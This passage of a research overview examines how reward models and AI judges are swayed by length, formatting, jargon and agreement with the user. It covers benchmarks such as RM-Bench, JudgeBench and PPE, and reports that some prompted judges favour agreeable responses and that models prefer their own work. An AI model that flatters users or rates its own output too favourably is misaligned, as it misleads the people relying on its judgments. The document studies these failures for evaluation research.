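Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF comes from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because the preference was strongest where users had made an invalid moral or personal claim. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may have been rewarding support for their own side in a quarrel. Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values using annotators recruited in five countries, had a slight preference against agreement. The requests and responses also differ between the datasets, so we can't tell from the table how much of the contrast comes from who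 was judging.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, annotators favour responses that agree with them for good reasons, but a judge trained on those labels may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Telling a bias from a benefit

Layout and length can help readers. Numbered steps let a reader find the step that went wrong, whereas a bare answer gives them nothing to check. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI system's responses were correct. They recognised a wrong response an estimated 54 per cent of the time if it was medium-length, 25 per cent if it was short and 31 per cent if it was long. An annotator who prefers a medium-length answer to a very short one may therefore be choosing the answer whose mistakes are easier to see.

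If votes for style were pure bias, removing the effect of style from a ranking should bring it closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement with the French votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.64 after adjustment for length and language as well. The ranking adjusted for formatting also matched all seven capability benchmarks they compared slightly less well than the raw one did, though every difference was small enough to be chance.

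One likely reason is that more capable models also tend to write longer and better organised answers, so the adjustment removes some real quality along with any bias. The test is weak, though, because only 38 models had a score on the index, and some of those that the adjustment moved furthest had none. The benchmarks also measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and a model can be good at both while writing answers that people don't enjoy reading.

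In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature of a response spurious if knowing it doesn't change the quality one should expect, given the request and the response's other features. Preference data alone can't show whether a feature is spurious, however many votes it includes, so researchers need either an independent check of quality or an experiment that deliberately changes the feature.

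With an independent check, they can compare how often annotators err in each direction. Suppose specialists examine 100 pairs and find the longer response better in 60 of them:

| Better response | Pairs | Annotators pick the longer | Annotators pick the shorter | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| Shorter | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Annotators pick the longer response 70 times. Much of this preference is justified, since perfect annotators would pick it 60 times. The bias is in the error rate, which is four times as high when the shorter response is better. Most labels are still right whether the better response is longer or shorter, so with enough data a judge could learn to pick the better one. That would no longer hold if annotators were right in only 16 of the 40 comparisons where the shorter response is better. Most datasets let researchers calculate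 only the overall share of votes for longer responses, which does not distinguish between these situations.

An experiment that changes only the style of a response can't show whether annotators give style too much weight. If two responses contain the same correct information, choosing the one with clearer headings is not a mistake, because it is easier to read. The preference becomes a bias when it outweighs something more important, as when annotators choose a neatly formatted wrong answer of $96 over a plain correct answer of $100. To measure that bias, researchers have to vary style and correctness separately and include pairs in which the worse answer has the better presentation.

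## Tests that change style and content separately

Researchers can vary style and correctness more easily when testing judges than when testing annotators. A judge can score thousands of edited responses in minutes, and a reward model scores each version independently, so earlier versions don't affect later scores.

### Edits and correlations

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT tended to give longer responses higher scores. That correlation can't show that length itself raised the scores, because the longer responses may also have contained more information or more headings. Researchers can rule out most such explanations by editing a response. If they pad it with repetition and change nothing else, both versions contain the same facts and mistakes, so any difference in score must come from the padding.

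An edit rarely changes only one thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model lengthened an answer about the benefits of exercise. The short version mentions the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and uses phrases like "muscular fortification". A judge that prefers the longer version might be responding to the length, the extra advice or the jargon.

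One remedy is to make the same edit to both responses in a pair and see whether the ranking changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out that putting quotation marks around a response preserves its meaning but could count as worse style, so a judge might reasonably lower its score. If both responses have the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature under study, then to remove it from the result. They compare the two rewritten versions and leave out the original. If the model tidies clumsy sentences whenever it rewrites, both versions benefit. The method can't correct for anything the model adds only along with the feature, such as the advice about jogging.

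### How RM-Bench works

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test that varies both correctness and style. It covers 1,327 requests in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a right answer and a wrong one. For maths and code, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each request several times, then kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people confirmed that the originals were correct and the edited versions contained errors. For safety, the right answer either refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

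These answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then produced two plainer versions of each, one with the same content but no formatting and one that is a short summary. Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one make nine pairings:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
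|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairings, the wrong answer has it in the Hard pairings, and the styles match in the Normal pairings. A judge's score on each split is its average accuracy over that split's three pairings.

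A judge that always recognised the right answer would score 100 per cent on all three splits. One that picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 on Easy, 50 on Normal and 0 on Hard. A judge that often missed mistakes but ignored style would get the same middling score on all three. The Normal score therefore measures how well a judge notices mistakes, and the gap between Easy and Hard measures how much style sways it.

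Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The one with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 per cent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, where guessing would score 50. Elaborate style and correctness affected this model's judgments about equally, so when the two conflicted, it chose the correct response about half the time.

The average hides large differences between subjects. On the Hard split, the same judge scored 28.4 per cent in maths and 30.7 per cent in code, so it preferred the wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time. Averaged over all three splits, it scored 95.7 per cent in safety, where the two answers are easy to tell apart because one refuses.

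Liu and colleagues also give another reward model's scores for three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct answer said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

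Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong maths and code answers still overlapped heavily.

A high Hard score doesn't prove that a judge attends to content either. A judge based on the chat model SOLAR scored 69.4 per cent on Hard, the best of the 20 leading judges, but only 57.5 on Easy. It did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so it seems to have favoured plain answers.

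RM-Bench's edits are imperfect. The short versions of the chat answers average 40 tokens, compared with more than 400 for the originals, and a user might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. The wrong chat answers are also longer than the right ones in the same style, averaging 489 tokens against 423 with Markdown, so even the Normal pairings don't match perfectly on length. These objections are weaker in maths, where the leading judge did worst. The right and wrong maths answers are almost equally long in every style, and even the short versions average about 320 tokens, which leaves room for the working.

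### Scores since 2024

Ordinary training still produces the same pattern. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset. Before they tried to correct its biases, the model averaged 87.6 per cent on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard across five training runs.

The best judges now do much better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest split scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for reward models they trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports results for generative judges.

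| Judge | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Reward model | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | Reward model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative judge | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative judge | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
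| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | Reward model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

More recent methods have not clearly outperformed these. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a general language model as the judge, reports an overall average of 91.5 per cent on RM-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 92.8 per cent for the standard Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

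The two standard 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table learned from the same 26 million pairs, but the one built on Llama scored 16 points higher on Hard than the one built on Qwen3. Their Easy scores were much closer. Judges trained on identical labels can therefore differ greatly in how much style sways them, which is consistent with the idea that the labels do not fully determine what a judge learns.

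Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The reward model internlm2-20b-reward scored 50.7 per cent on Hard in the original RM-Bench results and 62.8 in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper. The rise from below 50 to above 86 is too large to dismiss because of such discrepancies, but a difference of a few points may mean little. Even the standard Llama version loses 8.5 points between Normal and Hard. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so a judge may do well on it and still respond to other surface features.

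### Judges and people on the same edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they used 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same kind of pairs.

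Averaged over the five features, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the feature:

- **Lists.** The reward models disagreed with people only 12.6 per cent of the time. They strongly preferred responses with lists, and so did the annotators.
- **Agreement with the user.** The reward models chose the more agreeable response slightly less often than people did, yet they still went against the majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs, because they chose it on different pairs. The prompted judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.
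- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

On jargon and vagueness, these reward models failed even to predict people's verdicts. They behaved more like the judge in the coat example that prefers longer responses and picks two pages of repetition. When a cue accompanies approval in the training data, a judge can learn to favor it and keep favoring it in cases where people don't approve.

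The training data contained such cues, though some were weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response contained a list, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Annotators may have been less impressed by jargon in the edited pairs because it stood out more when little else differed.

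Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured it. Suppose each annotator has a three-in-four chance of giving the verdict that most people would give. The majority of three annotators would then differ from that verdict on about 16 per cent of pairs, and a judge that always predicted it would appear wrong that often. Annotators could also declare a tie, and the scoring formula treats a majority for "tie" as if people had not preferred the edited response. A reward model that preferred it would count as disagreeing with them, which could push the disagreement rate above 50 per cent for a feature that people don't care about. But a judge that regularly rewards jargon when people see no difference still predicts their verdicts poorly.

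The annotators in this experiment came from Prolific, except those for vagueness, who were a separate group. Neither group had labelled the reward models' training data, so the models may predict their own labellers somewhat better than they predict these annotators.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) sets a stricter standard for bias. It retains a suspected bias only if the judge's verdict conflicts with a human preference and edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the judge's scores. This avoids labeling a preference as a bias just because it looks suspicious, but it can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. Detecting a shared bias requires an independent check of correctness, which RM-Bench has.

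### Removing the question

A judge of mathematical solutions should need to know the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by deleting the question. In other versions they swapped in an unrelated question, randomized the numbers in the original question, or cut out part of the solution's working. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how far each change moved the judge's score in either direction.

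Deleting the question generally changed scores less than the other edits. Replacing the question's numbers changed scores most, especially on simple word problems. The team also used the judges for best-of-N sampling. The table shows the average percentage of correct picks on four maths benchmarks. The first two judges chose among 16 solutions and the third among eight.

| Judge | No judge, one solution | With the question | Question removed | Unrelated question |
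|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question. The first two rows seem to support this, but those judges' gains were small even with the question. The smaller Skywork judge improved on a single solution by only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. Removing the question reduced the Llama judge's gain of 10.4 points by 3.0, or more than a quarter.

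A judge that uses the question when it is available might still assess solutions accurately without it, because solutions often restate the problem. If a solution begins "let the original price be p, so 0.8p = 80", a reader can work out that an item cost $80 after a 20 per cent discount, and then check the rest of the solution.

The results with altered questions are also what a judge that tracks correctness should produce. Changing the numbers in a question makes a previously correct solution wrong, so its score should fall. Xu and colleagues report how much the scores moved but not whether they fell. When the question is unrelated, none of the solutions answers it, so a judge that uses the question has no good basis for ranking one above another. The Llama judge and the larger Skywork judge did about as well in this condition as having no judge, so they evidently do use the question when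 it is there.

Two findings do support the conclusion. The smaller Skywork judge kept nearly half of its gain even with an unrelated question, so it must have chosen partly by the solution alone. Changing the numbers in the question also moved scores more than swapping the whole question, although the solution is equally wrong in both cases. This suggests that the judge relies partly on whether the numbers in the question and the solution match.

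A sharper test would use solutions that are sound but answer a slightly different question. For example, "20 per cent of $80 is $16, so the price is $64" correctly works out the price of the coat after a further discount. A judge given the question should reject this solution, but a judge without the question would have no mistake to find.

These judges also learned from labels of whether each solution was correct, not which response annotators preferred, so the experiment can't show whether judges trained on preferences learn to predict annotators' verdicts. It does show that a judge trained on correctness labels can still miss things that correctness depends on.

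### Changing the wording

Replacing a few words with synonyms should rarely change which response is better or which one annotators would choose. A judge that changes its verdict after such an edit is failing both to track quality and to predict annotators' choices.

Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit, none tailored to a particular judge, to RewardBench, an older benchmark on which leading judges scored 95 per cent or more. Some edits added typing errors or put spaces around punctuation. In others, a language model paraphrased the request and both responses. The team also trained a reward model in the standard way, and paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the subject. Generative judges were about as fragile as reward models. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the unedited benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

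The benchmark's maths problems were flawed because every right answer put the final result in a box and every wrong answer put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one judge's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent, so part of its high score had come from recognising the box.

*reWordBench* measures the effect of fairly ordinary changes, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the worst case. It calculates which words in each response influence the score most, then has GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping when the judge's verdict flips.

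The paper applied the method to two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, using harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The method succeeded on 41.0 per cent of the pairs that the Llama 8B version had initially judged correctly, and on 37.8 per cent for a smaller version built on Qwen3. The same Llama model scored 86.5 per cent on the Hard split of RM-Bench, so a judge can resist length and formatting and still be sensitive to word choice.

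The method keeps searching until it finds a rewording that changes the verdict, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary rewording would change one. The two judges had also agreed with only 62 and 64 per cent of the labels before any rewording. Many of their correct verdicts may have depended on small differences in score, which are easy to reverse.

Some of the rewording may have changed the tone of a response as well as its words. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. The preferred response gently observes that the user seems to drink to calm down when stressed. The reworded version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is nearly the same, but the tone is more flippant, and an annotator might have changed their verdict too.

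## Judges scored against experts and checkable answers

Editing a response can show what affects a judge's score, but edited pairs are artificial, so they don't show how often a judge picks the better of two ordinary responses. To measure that, several teams have scored the same judges against both people's preferences and answers that a program or a specialist has checked. A judge that had learned only what people approve of should match their preferences well and do worse on the checked answers.

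### Votes and verified answers

Frick and colleagues put both tests into one benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The preference set is the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, in which 6,120 people compared 20 language models. The correctness set contains 2,555 prompts from five older benchmarks with automatic checks. One of four smaller language models answered each prompt 32 times, and a program marked every response right or wrong. The set leaves out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. For each prompt, the team drew five pairs of one right and one wrong response. Both responses come from the same model, so they tend to look alike, and the mistakes are the model's own.

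The table shows how often four judges picked the right response, in per cent. The last row is a baseline that chooses by length alone.

| Judge | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prompted) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| OffsetBias 8B (reward model) | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
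| InternLM2-7B (reward model) | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Length only | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

Athene agreed with 66.6 per cent of human votes and Claude with 67.3 per cent, and their average scores on correctness were also close. But Claude was better at maths, and Athene was 14 points better at code. A developer who looked only at the votes could not tell which judge to use for each task.

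The highest achievable score is lower on votes than on correctness, so scores of 67 per cent on votes and 69 per cent on correctness do not show that judges detect right answers about as well as they predict people. Each Arena pair has a single vote, and another voter might have chosen differently, so even a judge that always predicted the majority would miss many votes. Several strong prompted judges combined reached only 68.6 per cent on votes, whereas a perfect judge would score close to 100 per cent on the correctness set.

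The two sets also contain different prompts and responses, so researchers can't use the gap between a judge's two scores to measure how often it agrees with annotators when they are wrong. That would require the same pairs labelled both ways. Researchers can still compare the judges' rankings on the two sets.

### JudgeBench and the comparison across benchmarks

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a harder test of the same kind. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths problems and coding contest problems several times each, and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After removing answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format, they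 had 350 pairs of a right and a wrong answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

A prompted or generative judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. Random guessing each time would therefore score about 25 per cent. Order can't affect a reward model, so guessing would score 50 per cent. This difference matters for one of the main conclusions of Tan and colleagues, that reward models perform about as well as much larger general models. The five reward models they tested scored between 59 and 64 per cent and GPT-4o scored 57, but only GPT-4o had to give the same verdict twice.

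In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected scores for many judges on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, the older test on which leading judges had reached 95 per cent. The table shows some of these scores, which are for judges from 2024 and early 2025.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 90.4 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
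| OffsetBias 8B | Reward model | 89.0 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Reward model | 95.1 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative judge | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 84.2 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |

ArmoRM's score of 90.4 on RewardBench poorly predicted its performance elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Sixteen of the top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data, so their high scores were not independent.

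GPT-4o agreed with more votes than any other judge in the table but came second from last on JudgeBench. It may predict people's votes better than it identifies correct answers, but it also wrote the JudgeBench responses, so the pairs come from questions on which it is unreliable. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's score fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent, below GPT-4o's 53.9.

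The two PPE columns give a cleaner comparison. Across the eight older open reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, the correlation between agreement with votes and accuracy on correct answers is only about 0.15. OffsetBias, which its developers trained on data meant to counter judges' biases, came last of the eight on votes and second on correctness. If one adds the prompted and generative judges, the correlation rises to about 0.6. A much more capable judge tends to be better at both tasks, whereas among reward models of similar ability, agreement with voters says little about which one will recognise a right answer. (Eight judges within five points of each other is a small sample, so the 0.15 is only a rough figure.)

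These benchmarks are still in use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, lists JudgeBench among the current tests of judges, alongside newer ones such as VerifyBench, for expert-level science and maths, and LongJudgeBench, for long responses. But the scores in the table are out of date. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had already reached 80.9 per cent on JudgeBench, and Liu and colleagues' own reward models passed 73 per cent. The questions come from exams and contests on which the best models of 2026 do far better than GPT-4o did, so a current model would probably score higher still. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data.

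### Telling inability from learned approval

A judge that scores 60 per cent on JudgeBench may have learned to favour whatever impresses annotators, or it may be unable to work out which answer is correct. Better labels would help with the first problem, and a more capable model would help with the second.

A judge's score gives a clue to why it picks wrong answers. A judge that can't tell which answer is right should do about as well as guessing, while one that favours a feature more common in wrong answers should do worse, as the leading reward model of 2024 did on RM-Bench's hardest maths pairs. On JudgeBench's coding problems, four of the five reward models got exactly 21 of 42 pairs right, which suggests they couldn't tell which answers were right. But a single model wrote both responses in each pair, so the responses probably differ little in style, and a preference for certain styles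 would have had little effect on the scores. The JudgeBench results therefore don't rule out that these judges have learned such a preference.

A bias toward length could affect scores more on PPE's code problems, where the longer program was the wrong one in 69 per cent of the pairs. InternLM2-7B picked the right answer in 73 per cent of the maths pairs but only 44 per cent of the code pairs. With about 2,500 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain this. A mild preference for longer programs would produce this result, although Frick and colleagues did not test for one.

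Researchers can also ask the judge to solve the problem, as Tan and colleagues did with four general models. The table shows three of them, with the percentage of problems each solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
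| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Overall, each model judged answers about as well as it solved the problems. The fourth, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 57.7 and 56.9 per cent. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that judging depends on the ability to solve the problem.

The models judged maths solutions better than they solved maths problems, perhaps because a mistake is easier to notice in a finished solution than to avoid when writing one, but they were much worse at judging code than at solving coding problems. Claude solved 37 of the 42 coding problems but judged only 27 pairs correctly, so it misjudged at least ten problems that it could solve. Inability to solve the problem can't explain those ten failures. They might come from learned approval, from the difficulty of tracing someone else's program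 line by line, or from the rule that a judge must give the same verdict in both orders. Gemini's coding score of 26.2 per cent is almost exactly what a judge would get under that rule by guessing separately in each order.

More convincing evidence comes from varying how long one judge reasons before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high settings for this. Its training is the same at each setting, and so is whatever it has learned about what people like.

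| o3-mini's setting | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| High | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

On the reasoning puzzles, longer thinking removed two-thirds of the judge's errors, so those errors must have come from not working the puzzle out. Longer thinking helped much less with knowledge questions, as expected if the judge didn't know the relevant facts.

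These were all prompted judges. A reward model can't solve a problem itself, but researchers can test the language model it was built from. The nearest comparison in JudgeBench involves two generative judges that Skywork trained from Llama 3.1. The 8B judge scored 53.4 per cent, compared with 40.9 for the same Llama model when Tan and colleagues only prompted it, and the 70B judge scored 57.4, compared with 52.3. So training a model on verdicts can make it more accurate about facts and logic, but it doesn't always. The other trained judges scored between 13 and 40 per cent, though most of them started from older, weaker models.

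The most direct way to check a particular trained judge would be to collect problems that its underlying model always solves and see whether the judge still picks wrong answers to them. If it does, and its mistakes correlate with length or a confident tone, then it has the ability to identify the right answers but isn't using it.

### Agreement with specialists

When only specialists can check a piece of work, such as a legal argument or research, AI judges come closest to the specialists' verdicts if the judges are given the right answer.

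In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 prompted judges and three trained annotators marked 1,994 answers to questions about documents such as technical guides and company reports, with a reference answer for each question. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.80, and 27 of the 54 judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

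When judges are given the correct answer, a small model can score responses almost as well as a much larger one. Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to find the answer itself, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41 per cent and GPT-4o scored 57. This is further evidence that many of the low JudgeBench scores come from judges being unable to find the answer. It also means that developers can't assume a judge that marks well with an answer key will do well without one.

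Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, extended the approach to essays. Their benchmark has 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, with model answers by the professors who set them. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) each mark an essay, and the lowest of the three marks counts. To test this panel, three legal experts independently marked the same 50 essays from 0 to 10. The team then set one expert aside, averaged the other two, and asked whether the panel or the absent expert had come closer to that average. They did this for each expert in turn:

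| Expert set aside | Panel closer | Expert closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 |

The panel won every time, by margins that would rarely occur by chance. This is one of the best results for AI judges in any specialist field. Fan and colleagues conclude that the panel can replace human experts for these questions.

Several features of the test favoured the panel. Two legally trained members of the team revised the instructions in a pilot study until they were satisfied with the marks, and tuned them to follow the structure of the professors' answers. The experts differed from each other by almost two points on average, no doubt partly because some are stricter markers than others. A panel that avoids extreme marks will often be closer to the average of two people than a third person with strong views is, even if the third person understood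 the essay better. The experiment shows that the panel predicts lawyers' marks well when it has a model answer, but it provides no evidence about essays that reach a sound conclusion through reasoning the professor didn't think of. A judge tuned to the professor's structure might mark those essays too harshly.

Judges seem to do worse on open-ended work with no model answer. The research organisation Epoch AI has been giving AI models the tasks its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions graphic design and planning research projects, and reports that the leading models of October averaged 65 per cent by the standards Epoch applies to human work. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models met the standard for an employee on any task. The models also preferred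 their own output to better work by people.

A model may prefer its own work because it tends to overlook the same weaknesses when judging as it did when writing. Claude's drop to 44.8 per cent on pairs made from its own answers shows the same problem, and favouritism can't explain it because Claude had written both the right and the wrong answer. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks a model whether its work matches a specialist's is likely to get too favourable a reply. Epoch's finding concerns general models not trained as judges, and the standard is one organisation's idea of good research.

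### How reliable the specialists are

Scoring a judge against specialists makes sense only if the specialists are usually right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows that on hard questions they may be right little more than half the time. The researchers gave each of 319 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, to two clinicians, along with a long answer by GPT-4. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, far longer than most annotators get. One clinician answered all the questions and matched the official answer on 52.0 per cent of them. The nine who shared the role of second clinician matched it on between 50.7 and 58.8 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five options.

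A judge that always chose the official answer would have agreed with each of these clinicians on only 51 to 59 per cent of the questions. A developer who tested the judge against one of them might have thought it hardly worth using.

The official answers may not be fully reliable either. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too hard, that the answer key may be wrong, or that the clinicians, most of whom practised in Britain, may follow different guidelines from the Americans who wrote the exam. They marked all 97 questions as unreliable.

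The team's choice of questions also makes the specialists look worse than they would on ordinary ones. The team chose 80 per cent of the questions because GPT-4 had disagreed with the answer key. A capable model disagrees with the key when a question is difficult, but also when the key is wrong, so the set will contain a larger share of faulty questions than the exam it came from.

GPT-4's answers may have misled the clinicians too. For the last 170 questions, the team warned them that the model did poorly on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 57.6 per cent of the time, down from 69.1, and matched the official answer 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 45.6. The warning made no clear difference to the others. So at least one trained doctor, with half an hour and a search engine, seems to have given fluent wrong answers too much credit, as the crowd workers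 did in earlier experiments.

The labels for other subjects in *FindTheFlaws* are more reliable. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, reviewed 198 graduate-level science questions and disputed the official answer or the question itself in only seven. Two programmers checked each of about 650 solutions to coding problems, and a computer scientist settled 32 cases in which they disagreed with each other or with the original marking. But when two doctors read arguments about surgery sentence by sentence, they disagreed about whether to object to 479 of the 2,383 sentences, or a fifth. A judge that agreed with a specialist 80 per cent of the time would therefore be doing poorly on code but about as well as one could expect on surgery.

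Recchia and colleagues reported their medical results only for the 222 questions on which at least one clinician agreed with the answer key. This gives a more trustworthy standard but leaves out the hardest cases, where a judge's reliability matters most and is least known.

### Panels of judges share errors

When specialists are expensive or disagree, a panel of AI judges from different companies is an obvious substitute. If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and a unanimous verdict will almost never be wrong.

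Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption of independence. Nine prompted judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The verdict of the majority among 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

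effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

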